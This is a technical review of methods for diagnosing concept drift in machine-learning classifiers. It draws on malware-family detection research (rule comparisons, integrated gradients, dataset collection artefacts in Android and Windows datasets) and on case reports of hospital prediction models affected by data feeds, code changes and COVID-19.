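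The classifiers in the study sorted malware into families. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* reports that they used control-flow graph embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each graph, and that the study tried three types of classifier in two configurations each. Zola and colleagues observed clear drops in performance even for models trained on larger datasets. They conclude that it may be better to train on smaller but recent datasets and to retrain after a few months.

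This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that retraining on only the latest three months recovered most of the lost performance on Windows files. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows* (2024) suggests that older data can hurt because a classifier may rely on features that identify older malware well but no longer occur in newer samples. The paper therefore proposes a graph neural network to learn control-flow graph features that stay the same before and after the drift. Old data can still be worth keeping if old variants return.

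The third step matters most for a diagnosis, and embeddings make it harder. One number in an embedding usually depends on many parts of the graph, so an analyst who knows that the number changed may still have no single function or instruction to look up.

### Rules before and after a known change

Rules are easier to read than embeddings. In their 2026 study, Jurečková and Jureček used RIPPER, a 1995 algorithm that learns if–then rules from examples. They ran it separately on the original files of a malware family and on modified versions, then compared the two sets of rules.

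The modified files came from MAB-Malware, a program that makes malware harder to detect. It tries changes to a file until a given classifier labels it benign, then undoes any unnecessary changes. It may add or rename a section, append harmless data, erase a certificate or debugging information, or replace code with equivalent code. The researchers kept only the files that were labeled benign by a classifier trained on EMBER, the Windows dataset that Chen and colleagues also used.

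The paper prints one set of six rules, for a family of password stealers called Agensla. The rules use three features, f1, f2 and f3, and every rule requires f3 to equal 72. Together they amount to little more than "f3 = 72", because the other conditions exclude very few files. If f2 can only be 0 or 1, the rules allow any f1 that is at most 6 or at least 10, whatever the value of f2. The example doesn't name the features, so a reader can't tell what "f3 = 72" means for the program.

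There is no matching set for the modified Agensla files. An invented pair shows what a comparison might look like:

| Files | Rule for the family |
|---|---|
| Original | 5 sections AND has debugging information |
| Modified | 6 sections AND has no debugging information |

An analyst would correctly learn from these rules that the files have gained a section and lost their debugging information, which could explain why a classifier now misses them. But the malware still steals the same passwords, because MAB-Malware is meant to preserve the malware's behaviour.

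To measure drift, the researchers applied both sets of rules to the same files and calculated the share on which the two sets disagreed. If they disagree on 120 of 1,000 files, the distance is 0.12. Rules learned from different samples differ a little by chance, so the researchers also split each original family in half, learned rules from each half and measured the distance between them. This gave a baseline, which LAMDA's comparison of monthly feature lists lacked. The researchers set the threshold for drift halfway between the average distance for the halves and the average distance between original and modified families. For example, averages of 0.02 and 0.30 give a threshold of 0.16.

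The researchers tested six families with eight different numbers of features, from 3 to 100, and ran each combination ten times. The method gave the right answer in 92.08% of the 480 tests. It made no errors on Agensla or Mokes, but was wrong in 22.5% of the tests on DCRat, a program for controlling a victim's computer remotely.

These figures concern how well drift is detected. A more useful test for diagnosis would check whether the changed rules match the changes that MAB-Malware made. The researchers could have checked this because the program makes its changes one by one, but they don't report such a test. The distance can't replace it, because two sets of rules that pick out the same files have a distance of zero even if they use different features. Setting the threshold also requires examples of drifted files, which an analyst may not have when a real family starts to change.

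### Rules across real time windows

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) studied real changes instead, using the six largest malware families in EMBER2024, a newer version of the dataset. These families range from 25,296 samples (Upatre) to 174,466 (Berbew). For each two-month period, they trained a decision tree, in which each path is a rule made up of tests on a file's features.

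They then calculated how important each feature was in each period's rules. For each feature, they found the share of each rule's conditions that concerned it, added these shares across the rules, and scaled the totals so that all features' scores added up to 1. Suppose one rule has one condition on entropy and one on an import, while another has two on entropy and one on the import. Entropy's total is 1/2 + 2/3 and the import's is 1/2 + 1/3, which gives scaled scores of about 0.58 and 0.42. If the next period's rules use only the import, entropy's score becomes 0 and the import's becomes 1. The researchers compared the scores of consecutive periods, mainly by their correlation, to see how much the rules had changed.

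They expected changes in the rules to correlate with changes in accuracy. For trees that separated one family from another, the best measure had an average rank correlation of 0.419 with the change in accuracy in the next period. Family averages ranged from 0.09 for Cosmu to 0.81 for Expiro. RIPPER rules gave an average of 0.329, and Transcendent, an existing method that rejects predictions on unusual samples, gave 0.230.

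The results were inconsistent for trees that separated a family from benign files. One measure of change in the rules had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for the Wacatac family and −0.85 for Cosmu, so an analyst couldn't know in advance whether a large change in the rules meant that accuracy would rise or fall. Shorter periods didn't help, and with two-week windows the highest average correlation was only 0.109.

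Even the high correlations could be due to chance, because the study had few time windows. With only five pairs of values, for example, two unrelated series have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15. The researchers also tried several measures and reported the strongest ones, which makes it more likely that a high value arose by chance.

Accuracy for Wacatac fell to 60% in the middle of the year, while it stayed around 98% for four other families. The drop was a natural place for closer analysis, but the paper includes no rules for any period, so it doesn't show which conditions changed when accuracy fell.

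The choice of features would also have limited such an analysis. To keep the trees simple, Kalný and colleagues reduced 2,568 features to ten, with little effect on accuracy. Seven of the ten are hashed, meaning a formula assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots, and different names can share a slot. A rule about slot 52 for imported libraries therefore doesn't show which library is involved. The analyst would have to return to the files and list the libraries in that slot before and after the change.

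The dates can also be wrong, because malware authors can change the timestamp in the header. The researchers removed about 10% of the samples because their timestamps didn't fit the date of first submission to VirusTotal. This makes the time windows more reliable, but it may also remove malware whose authors tried hardest to hide its origin.

### Integrated gradients for a drift score

Rules describe a whole family. Attributions can explain why a detector considers a particular file unusual. Several recent detectors of this kind use a triplet autoencoder, a relative of the contrastive autoencoder in CADE. It learns from three files at a time, two from the same family and one from another. The loss is

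max(0, d_same − d_other + m)

where d_same is the distance between the two files of the same family after compression, d_other is the distance from one of them to the third file, and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 0.5 and 2.0 give no loss, while 1.5 and 2.0 give a loss of 0.5. Training therefore brings each family's files closer together than files from different families. A clustering method called DBSCAN then groups files that lie in dense regions and leaves isolated ones outside.

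*Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (2025) uses this design to find new families in Android and Windows data. *FARM* (2026) extends it to changes within known families and adapts the classifier using a few labelled samples. It reached an average F1 of 0.85 on unseen families in BenchMFC, a dataset of Windows malware.

Neither result explains why a file is unusual. *Explaining concept drift in Windows PE malware with integrated gradients and behavioral analysis* (*Cybersecurity*, 2026), by the same team as the 2024 packing study, addresses this question. According to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, the study applies integrated gradients to the drift score of a triplet autoencoder with DBSCAN. The data are known families from BenchMFC in chronological order, so the study concerns changes within families.

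Integrated gradients compares a file x with a baseline x′, for example a typical older file of the family. It moves from the baseline to the file in small steps and records how strongly the score F reacts to each feature along the way. The attribution of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

and the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Take a simplified drift score with two features, F = x_1² + x_2², which is the squared distance from a family's centre at (0, 0). For a file at (3, 1) the score is 10. With the centre as the baseline, the first feature gets 9 and the second gets 1.

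With a baseline of (3, 0), the first feature gets an attribution of 0 because the two files have the same value for it, and the second still gets 1. An attribution therefore explains the difference from a chosen baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can hide the feature that changed most since the training period.

#### The Drift Correction Rate

The 2026 study checks its attributions with a measure called the Drift Correction Rate. Alharbi and Syed say it measures whether the feature-level explanation is consistent with the detector's decision about drift. CADE's replacement test on FakeDoc had the same purpose. In a test of that kind, for example, if 150 of 200 flagged files no longer counted as drifting after the replacement, the rate would be 75%.

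A high rate would show that the explanation has found the features that matter to the detector, but those features may be trivial. If the detector flags files because of a new compiler's version number in the header, resetting that number corrects the "drift" 100% of the time.

#### Behavioural profiles

The study therefore adds a comparison that doesn't depend on the attributions. It uses capa, an open-source tool that identifies what a program can do, and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. It builds one profile of capabilities and techniques for the files the detector flags as drifted and another for the rest.

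Two measures compare the profiles. Jaccard similarity is 1 minus the Jaccard distance, which LAMDA used for lists of features. It ignores how common the techniques are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does take frequency into account. It measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is zero if the distributions are equal. If both groups contain the same techniques, but stealing passwords is common in one and rare in the other, the Jaccard similarity is 1 while the divergence is above zero.

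The profiles differed more clearly in some families than in others. Where the difference was clear, the detector may have found a change in behaviour. In the other families, the files changed in ways that the profiles don't capture, such as a new layout of sections. Alharbi and Syed therefore treat the comparison as additional evidence, not as a general confirmation of the detector.

Profiles can also differ simply because some files are packed. When capa works from the file alone, packing can hide capabilities from it. If a family's authors started using a packer, the family would seem to have lost most of its abilities even though its behavior had not changed.

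The profiles describe groups, so they can't confirm the explanation of any single file. Alharbi and Syed propose a check for individual files, but it tests explanations of a malware detector, not of a drift score. The check translates the most important features into ATT&CK techniques where possible and compares these with the techniques that capa found. If the features suggest four techniques, capa lists six, and three appear in both lists, the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. Files whose main features don't correspond to any behaviour get no score. Alharbi and Syed plan to repeat the comparison with a shuffled translation table to find out how much agreement arises by chance. They have only planned the evaluation so far and have no results.

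### New behaviour, a new compiler or packing

If a malware family's newer files import a Windows function that can take screenshots, its developers may have added spying. They may instead have linked a new version of a library that imports the function, although the malware never calls it. The function may also have been in the older files all along, hidden from the list of imports because those files were packed.

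The division into natural, environmental and polymorphic evolution suggests where to look for further clues. Each cause tends to leave different traces, though none of these is conclusive alone:

| | New behaviour | New compiler or library | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | A few related functions appear | Functions from standard libraries change | Most functions disappear |
| Entropy | Little change | Little change | Rises sharply |
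| Instructions after unpacking | New code in some places | Small changes throughout | Almost the same |
| Benign files from the same months | No similar change | Often the same change | Similar change only if they use the packer |

Comparing malware with benign files takes little extra work, because most malware datasets include both. If a header field changes in malware and benign files in the same month, a compiler update is a better explanation than a change by the malware writers. Earlier work cited by Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia showed that researchers can also identify the compiler from the machine code.

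Packing alone may explain a large loss of accuracy. Guldemir and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise malware families from a file's first 200 instructions, and tested it on BODMAS, a dataset of Windows malware spanning 13 months. They found that packing significantly affected the network's accuracy, some packers more than others. The first instructions in a packed file may belong to the packer, so files from different families can look alike.

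A change in the mix of packers can lower performance, just as a change in the mix of families can, even if no family changes its behaviour. Guldemir and colleagues identified packers with a program called Detect It Easy. With these labels, an analyst can calculate accuracy for each packer and month, and see how much of a decline comes from the change in mix.

Unpacking the files and comparing them again is a more direct test, but unpacking can introduce errors. In the Agent family, copies of the same program looked different after unpacking. Running the program in a sandbox can confirm that it takes screenshots, but the older files have to go through the same sandbox before anyone can call the behaviour new. If no screenshot appears, the malware may have detected the sandbox or waited for a command that never came.

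## Audits of how the data were collected and processed

A classifier can get worse because the world changed or because the way it was recorded changed. The practitioners Yang and colleagues interviewed for DriftVis had seen both. A new batch of motherboards caused problems for a quality-control program, and a moved camera caused problems for a video model.

P(X) changed in both cases, and a drift detector could have raised the same alarm. When the camera moved, the scene in front of it stayed the same, so moving the camera back would fix the model. The motherboards themselves were different, so the program needed examples of the new ones.

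The moved camera did harm because the deployed model had to work with its pictures. In a research dataset, a change in how the data were collected can lower a classifier's score without harming users. For example, if a researcher takes the 2016 apps from one store and the 2017 apps from another, the score may fall in January 2017 even though apps in general did not change that month. An audit looks for such collection artefacts.

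### TESSERACT's three rules

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, the extended version of the 2019 study, set three rules for a fair test of a malware classifier:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Goodware and malware must come from the same time window.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

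Random cross-validation breaks the first rule. It splits the data at random into, say, ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training on the other nine. The training data then usually contain a few apps from every malware family, including families that no one could have known about at the time. Using goodware that is newer than the malware breaks the second rule. A classifier can then separate the two by Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

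The third rule matters because F1 depends on the class ratio. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of goodware. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it correctly detects 70 and raises 18 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.74. If 900 are malicious, it correctly detects 630 and raises 2 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.82. If the share of malware in a collection varies from month to month, F1 will vary too, even if the classifier catches the same fraction of malware throughout.

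The researchers measured the effect of the first two rules on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, with 10% malware in training and testing:

| Setting | F1 of Drebin | F1 of DeepDrebin (a neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tested on past and future apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Goodware and malware from different years | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules followed | 0.47 | 0.36 |

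An analyst who measured a decline from 0.85 would be looking for the cause of a drop that had not occurred in any deployed classifier.

### Two datasets for the same five years

Following the rules is not enough to make results comparable. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow and colleagues compared two datasets that follow them, APIGraph and Transcendent, both covering 2014 to 2018. Five classifiers all scored consistently higher on APIGraph. The researchers measured performance by AUT (area under time), roughly the average of the monthly F1 scores. When they trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, its AUT averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

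The datasets also give different pictures of how Android malware changed. For each month, the researchers calculated the family overlap, the share of malware that belongs to a family already present in the 2014 training data. New families steadily replaced the old ones in Transcendent, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. An analyst could therefore attribute drift to new families in Transcendent but find little sign of them in APIGraph.

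| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Date used | First submission to VirusTotal | Last change to the app's code file |
| Antivirus engines needed to count as malware | 15 | 4 |
| Goodware found on Google Play | 99.99% | 95.33% |
| Malware found on Google Play | 10.13% | 49.29% |
| Largest other source of malware | VirusShare, a malware archive (81.93%) | Anzhi, an app market (37.57%) |

#### Dates

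Attackers can easily change the date in an app's code file, and Android's developer tools have removed it by default since 2016. Even correct dates can be misleading, because old malware reappears. To test this, Chow and colleagues repeated Transcendent's sampling procedure three times on the AndroZoo archive as of May 2025 and three times on a reconstruction of the archive as of 2019. Both sets of samples covered the same months, with the same number of malicious apps per month.

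The 2025 samples had a higher family overlap for 2017 and 2018, apparently because AndroZoo had gained more apps that were dated to those years but belonged to old families. Those years therefore seem to contain less new malware when sampled later.

The date when an app reached VirusTotal is no more reliable. The researchers compared it with the Google Play publication date for about 430,000 apps published between 2021 and 2023. Their method stretches and shifts one timeline to fit another, so a constant delay in reaching VirusTotal would not have worsened the fit. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates still fitted the publication dates no better than randomly chosen dates after publication did.

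The researchers recommend publication dates for studying what is in a market. These are the right dates for a classifier that checks new uploads, but an old program will look new if someone uploads it again. An analyst who wants to know how malware writers changed their code needs creation dates, despite their faults.

#### Antivirus thresholds

VirusTotal reports how many antivirus engines flag an app, and researchers choose how many flags make it malware. Apps with fewer flags usually drop out of the dataset altogether. In AndroZoo, a threshold of four removes over 56% of all apps with at least one flag. Chow and colleagues drew new malware samples with thresholds of 2, 4 and 15 and tested HCC, a neural network that was among the best of the five classifiers. The table gives its AUT, with the original datasets marked by an asterisk:

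| Engines needed | APIGraph, all test months | APIGraph, last 18 months | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.46* |
| 15 | 0.84* | 0.84* | 0.50 |

In APIGraph, a lower threshold reveals a late decline that does not appear in the original dataset. A likely reason is that malware recognised by only two engines is also harder for a classifier to recognise. In Transcendent, the threshold made no significant difference.

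The threshold can't explain most of the gap between the datasets, because HCC still scores 0.83 on one and 0.46 on the other when both use a threshold of four engines. The type of date is probably not the main reason either. The researchers used creation dates when they resampled APIGraph, because they could not get VirusTotal's dates for every app, and the score hardly changed.

#### App markets

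That leaves the sources of the apps. Chow and colleagues collected 30,000 apps from Google Play and 30,000 from other markets, half of them malicious in each case. They then trained and tested classifiers on different combinations and ignored the apps' dates, so ageing could not explain the differences in F1:

| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
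| Google Play | Half Google Play, half other markets | 0.422 | 0.417 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same as training | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Malware from Google Play, goodware from other markets | 0.082 | 0.076 |

The last two rows show that the classifiers had largely learned to recognise the market. This probably inflates the scores on APIGraph, where nearly all the goodware but only a tenth of the malware comes from Google Play.

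The second row is more worrying for drift forensics. A change in the mix of markets cut Drebin's F1 from 0.776 to 0.422, so if a collection shifts from Google Play towards other markets over the years, the result will look like severe drift.

The researchers do not calculate how much date, threshold and source each contribute to the gap between APIGraph and Transcendent. They could do so by building eight datasets, one for every combination of two dates, two thresholds and two sources, and then using Shapley values to divide the gap among the three factors.

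They also surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 violate at least three of their five recommendations. The fifth concerns a dataset's size, which none of the 42 justified.

### Temporal luck

A result can also depend on which year a researcher happens to choose for training. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They trained each classifier on one year of Transcendent and tested it on the next:

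| Classifier | 2014 → 2015 | 2015 → 2016 | 2016 → 2017 | 2017 → 2018 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

MalScan, which analyses the graph of function calls in an app, is the best of the three in the last column of years and the worst in the others. A test on 2018 alone could have ranked it first. The researchers therefore propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the splits, which they call the A-AUT.

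Temporal luck affects a diagnosis as well as a ranking. A classifier trained on 2014 data might miss a family only because the family happened to be rare that year, and training on 2015 data might have avoided the problem. A suspected cause that appears with several training years is less likely to be a peculiarity of one of them.

### The dataset behind the 2023 diagnosis

In 2023, Chow and colleagues traced a classifier's decline on the 259,230 apps in Transcendent to the Dnotua and Airpush families. Their later paper reports that these apps were collected in two rounds. In mid-2017, researchers sampled apps from 2014 to 2016, and in early 2019 they sampled apps from 2017 and 2018. The number of apps per month varied in the first round but was fixed at 500 malicious and 5,000 benign in the second.

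Dnotua first appears in January 2017, the same month the second round begins. The preceding months also have little data because AndroZoo crawled fewer apps in the last quarter of 2016.

The sudden arrival of Dnotua may be partly an artefact of how the apps were collected. A Dnotua app created in 2016 that AndroZoo found only in 2018 could not have entered the first round, while a similar app from January 2017 had two years to be found before the second. AndroZoo records when it crawled each app, so an analyst could count how many Dnotua apps with earlier dates were found too late for the first round. Even if the arrival is partly an artefact, that does not refute the finding that the classifier missed Dnotua for lack of examples, because classifiers trained on other families caught almost none of its apps.

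Some of the growth was probably real. Dnotua also grew sharply from 2016 to 2017 in McNdroid, a separate sample from AndroZoo. The McNdroid data show that the family existed before it appeared in Transcendent. Airpush's burst in July 2016 does not fall between the two rounds, so the change of round can't explain it.

In the temporal-luck table, Drebin and DeepDrebin score lowest when they train on 2016 and test on 2017, the only pair of years from different collection rounds. The low scores could have come from the change in collection round or from a real wave of new malware in 2017.

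Family names are another weak point. The 2023 study used AVClass2 and got 177 families, while the later paper used Euphony and lists 492 for the same dataset. Some of what counts as a family evolving under one tool may count as a new family under the other.

The Android data of Chen and colleagues also come from different sources in different years. They took the 2015–2016 apps from one existing dataset and the 2017–2018 apps from another, then sampled the 2019–2021 apps themselves. The changes of source should have little effect on their comparison of fixed and updated features, because both classifiers were given the same apps. But these changes may have contributed to the decline in performance of the classifier they never retrained.

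### Harder malware in EMBER's 2018 data

Elastic, which publishes EMBER, warns researchers whose studies cover both 2017 and 2018 that the 2018 files were deliberately chosen to be harder. *EMBER Improvements* (2019), the abstract of a talk at the CAMLIS conference, reports that the new selection process for 2018 also removed the worst outliers and reduced duplicates. Having fewer duplicates also makes a test harder, because a classifier that recognises one copy will recognise the others.

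The 17% fall in F1 that Chen and colleagues measured at the start of 2018 is therefore partly a result of how the files were selected. The new selection process could have caused both the fall and the sudden increase in new function names and other strings at that time, which they suggested as the explanation for the fall. To separate selection from drift, someone would have to apply the 2018 process to the original pool of files from 2017 and compare the two years again.

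The 2018 release also changed the processing. It corrected the calculation of some import features and used a newer version of LIEF, the program that reads the files. The same file could therefore have different feature values in the 2018 data and the original 2017 data. Elastic warns that a model's results are unpredictable if its training and test features come from different versions of LIEF. The makers recalculated the 2017 features to match the 2018 release, so researchers can avoid this artefact by using the recalculated version.

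### Testing population change and pipeline faults together

In a working system, the population and the software that processes its data can change in the same week. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Leest and colleagues proposed a way to test both together. Their main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel.

A fault in processing can look like conditional shift. Suppose 60% of 100 inactive customers cancel, as do 10% of 900 active customers. A database join then fails for half of the active customers, and the software records their activity as zero. The group with zero recorded activity grows from 100 to 550 and now includes 105 who will cancel. The cancellation rate in this group falls from 60% to 19%, although no customer has changed their behaviour.

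The researchers show that an analyst who assumes the wrong source of a shift can misjudge the model's performance. One common method reweights old customers to match the new data, which treats every shift as a change in the population. When less active customers really became more common, its estimate of the model's F1 was off by only 0.01. When the join failed, it was off by 0.16, worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. A method that treats every shift as a change in recording was off by 0.41 when the population changed and by 0.05 when the join failed.

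Their own procedure starts from old data with known labels and re-creates the new conditions on them:

1. The pipeline records how it produced each feature, for example whether a join succeeded, how old a table was or which version of the code ran.
2. The analyst compares these records between the old and new data to find the steps that changed.
3. The program imposes the same faults on the old data. If age is now missing for 60% of customers, it deletes 60% of the old ages and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does.
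4. It reweights the old customers to match the new population, using only features that the faults have not affected.
5. It runs the model on the altered data and compares the predictions with the known labels. This gives an estimate of the model's current performance.
6. It repeats the test with one fault removed. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

The researchers tested the procedure on real datasets with simulated faults. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data:

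| Changes re-created on the old data | TableShift (12 public datasets) | Customer cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 11.21 |
| Population only | 3.80 | 9.51 |
| Faults only | 3.95 | 10.23 |
| Both | 2.63 | 6.84 |

Re-creating both changes was usually best, but not always. On a dataset of loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1. The estimates for the cancellation model were also off by almost seven points on average, which is enough to hide a serious decline.

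Including the population change made the estimates of repair gains more accurate for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure in the comparison.

In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, the join with the customer-profile table failed for many customers, but repairing it would have improved performance only a little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have improved it the most. By week 12, the data on listening activity were badly out of date, yet restoring them would have lowered F1, because the model would have found fewer of the customers who cancelled. A large fault may therefore contribute little to a drop in performance.

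The procedure missed a sharp decline in week 8. The observed cancellation rate had nearly doubled since the week before, and the decline occurred even without the simulated faults. The researchers do not know its cause.

The main experiments also assume that the analyst has found every fault. When there were four faults at once and the analyst knew of only some, the estimates got worse but remained useful. The researchers did not test what happens if the analyst blames the wrong step. The causal system maps they proposed earlier might help find the right step.

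An analyst working after the fact already has the new labels and can measure current performance directly. The repair test is still useful, and the labels can make it more accurate. When the researchers added the labels to the reweighting, the average error in the estimated repair gain for missing data on TableShift fell from 0.68 to 0.56 points of F1.

### An order of checks

These cases suggest an order in which to look for artefacts before naming a cause in the world. The cheapest checks come first:

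1. Count the samples in each month by class, source and family. Transcendent's 75 apps for December 2016 are too few to support a diagnosis.
2. Read the documentation and list the dates when a collection round, selection rule, sensor or program changed. Compare them with the date of the drop.
3. Look at raw records from before and after the drop, and recalculate the features of both periods with the same software. A moved camera would be obvious at this point.
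4. Apply the same labelling rule and class ratio to the whole period, and calculate performance separately for each source.
5. Sort the samples by another kind of date and see whether the drop moves.
6. Draw new samples and repeat the test with other training years.
7. Look for the same change in data that someone else collected in another way.

A drop in performance that disappears when the analyst corrects the processing in step 3 was probably an artefact. Step 4 needs more care because its result can have two explanations. If performance is steady within each market and only the mix of markets has changed, the collector may have changed the sources, or malware writers may have moved from one market to another. To tell which, the analyst has to find out how the collector chose the apps.

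Agreement between datasets is weak evidence if they share a source. The apps in Transcendent and McNdroid, and most of those used by Chen and colleagues, come from AndroZoo, so a change in what AndroZoo crawls could affect all three datasets. An antivirus company's dated detections of Dnotua on customers' phones would be better evidence of when the family spread.

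## Case reports from hospital classifiers

Most malware studies replay archived data, and researchers can seldom find out what malware writers did or when. Hospitals keep better records, which show when a ward opened, when a laboratory changed its codes and when engineers upgraded a scanner. In some hospital studies, researchers also follow a classifier while it is running, so they can compare the data it received each day with the same patients' records a year later.

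A record is good evidence of a cause if someone made it for another purpose and did not derive it from the classifier's scores. Even so, an upgrade log shows only when an upgrade took place. To show that the upgrade made the classifier worse, the analyst needs a comparison in which little else differs, or a repair that restores performance.

### Passing time and a different data feed

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier at the University of Michigan's hospital that predicts which patients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium, during their stay. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from a research data warehouse. Records take between a day and a week to reach the warehouse, which is too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The classifier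 ran on this feed from July 2020 to June 2021. Clinicians did not see its predictions, so the predictions could not affect the outcomes.

Comparing the live results with the previous year's warehouse results would have mixed two changes, the new year and the new feed. The researchers therefore extracted the live period's patients from the warehouse as well:

| Data source | Period | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) |
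|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Warehouse | 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed | 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of time, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the feed. The AUC rose by 0.005 over time and fell by 0.016 because of the feed, for a net loss of 0.011.

This supports the researchers' conclusion that the feed did more harm than the passing year, but the evidence is weak. Only 157 patients developed the infection in the first year and 188 in the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The researchers also calculated their intervals by resampling each dataset separately. The two datasets for 2020–21 contain the same patients, so resampling each patient's two records together would have tested the feed's effect more sensitively.

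The Brier score shows the opposite pattern, rising by 0.023 over time and by only 0.003 because of the feed. Since more than 99% of patients stayed free of the infection, nearly all of the increase must come from higher risk scores for uninfected patients. The risk scores were poor estimates of risk in both years. Predicting a 0.7% risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.007.

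The calculation also uses a fixed order, with time first and feed second. Reversing the order would require live data from 2019–20, when the feed did not exist, so nobody can calculate a Shapley value here.

To find out what was wrong with the feed, the researchers took data from the first half of the study, when the live AUC was 0.769, and replaced one group of live features at a time with the warehouse's values. Replacing the history of medications from earlier stays raised the AUC to 0.787, and no other group raised it above 0.774. Missed runs explained most of the extreme cases. The scores from the two sources differed by at least 0.5 in 46 stays, and according to the run log, the live system had failed to run on many days in 41 of them.

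Part of the warehouse's advantage may come from hindsight. Staff change medication dates as treatment plans change, and flags for abnormal laboratory results can appear up to a day after the results. If the warehouse contains corrections made after the prediction, no live system could match it. Part of the loss would then be an artefact of how the data were collected, like some of the apparent drift in malware data.

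The explanations for the effect of time are also untested. The hospital opened new units for COVID-19 patients, which fits the observed changes in ward locations and admission types. But the researchers also selected patients differently, using administrative codes in 2019–20 and the hospital's daily census in 2020–21. They did not measure how much this difference contributed to the effect.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a lower AUC for a live model that predicts deaths after surgery, but the live patients also differed from those in the original study. The result would have been much harder to interpret without the third dataset.

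### Renamed measurements

A hospital can change how it records a measurement without changing how it treats patients. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied such a case in 21,877 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. The public data hides the dates, but the researchers got permission to use the true years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, which changed the code for heart rate from 211 to 220045. A classifier trained on the old codes would treat every later heart rate as missing.

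The researchers trained classifiers to predict deaths in intensive care, using all earlier years to predict each new one. Performance fell sharply in 2008. They then had experts merge the 181 original codes into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart-rate codes became one feature. The table gives the largest drop in AUC from the first test year to any later one:

| Classifier | Original codes | Merged codes |
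|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

This is strong evidence for the named cause. The database's documentation confirms the change of system, and a repair aimed at the codes removed most of the loss for three of the four classifiers. But the experts also merged codes within a single system, such as those for three ways of measuring blood sugar, and this merging may have helped for other reasons. Linking each old code only to its direct successor would have been a cleaner test. The remaining losses could come from changes in patients or treatment, which the study does not separate. The study replayed archived data, so it shows what would have happened to a classifier in use.

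*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes Control Tower, a live model at the Mayo Clinic that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Four team members took turns checking its inputs and scores twice a week. They noticed that troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart damage, seemed to be getting rarer. The cause was a new laboratory code that was not in the training data. The team assigned the new code to the old feature, and their error log lists the problem as fixed on 30 July 2021.

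The laboratory code explains why the feature shifted. But the team had no true labels for monitoring and reports no accuracy figures from before and after the repair, so it is unclear whether the missing tests made the predictions worse.

### An emergency department during COVID-19

An epidemic is harder to isolate as a cause of drift because it changes patients, treatment and record-keeping at the same time. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues trained a model to predict which emergency patients at Southampton General Hospital would be admitted (*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, 2021). Its AUC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the UK's March 2020 lockdown to 0.826 on 4,726 visits afterwards.

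The researchers kept the model fixed and tracked its SHAP values, a form of feature attribution, week by week. Far more patients were being admitted, which made the values larger overall. To correct for this, they divided each feature's absolute SHAP value by the sum of the absolute values for that visit. For example, three features with values of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

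The shares of breathing rate and mode of arrival rose, while the share of the patient's main complaint fell. Records from outside the model help to explain each change:

- The hospital used vital signs to assess the risk of COVID-19, and staff recorded them for more patients.
- Fewer patients walked in, in line with national figures that show a 57% drop in emergency visits in April 2020.
- The record system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult".

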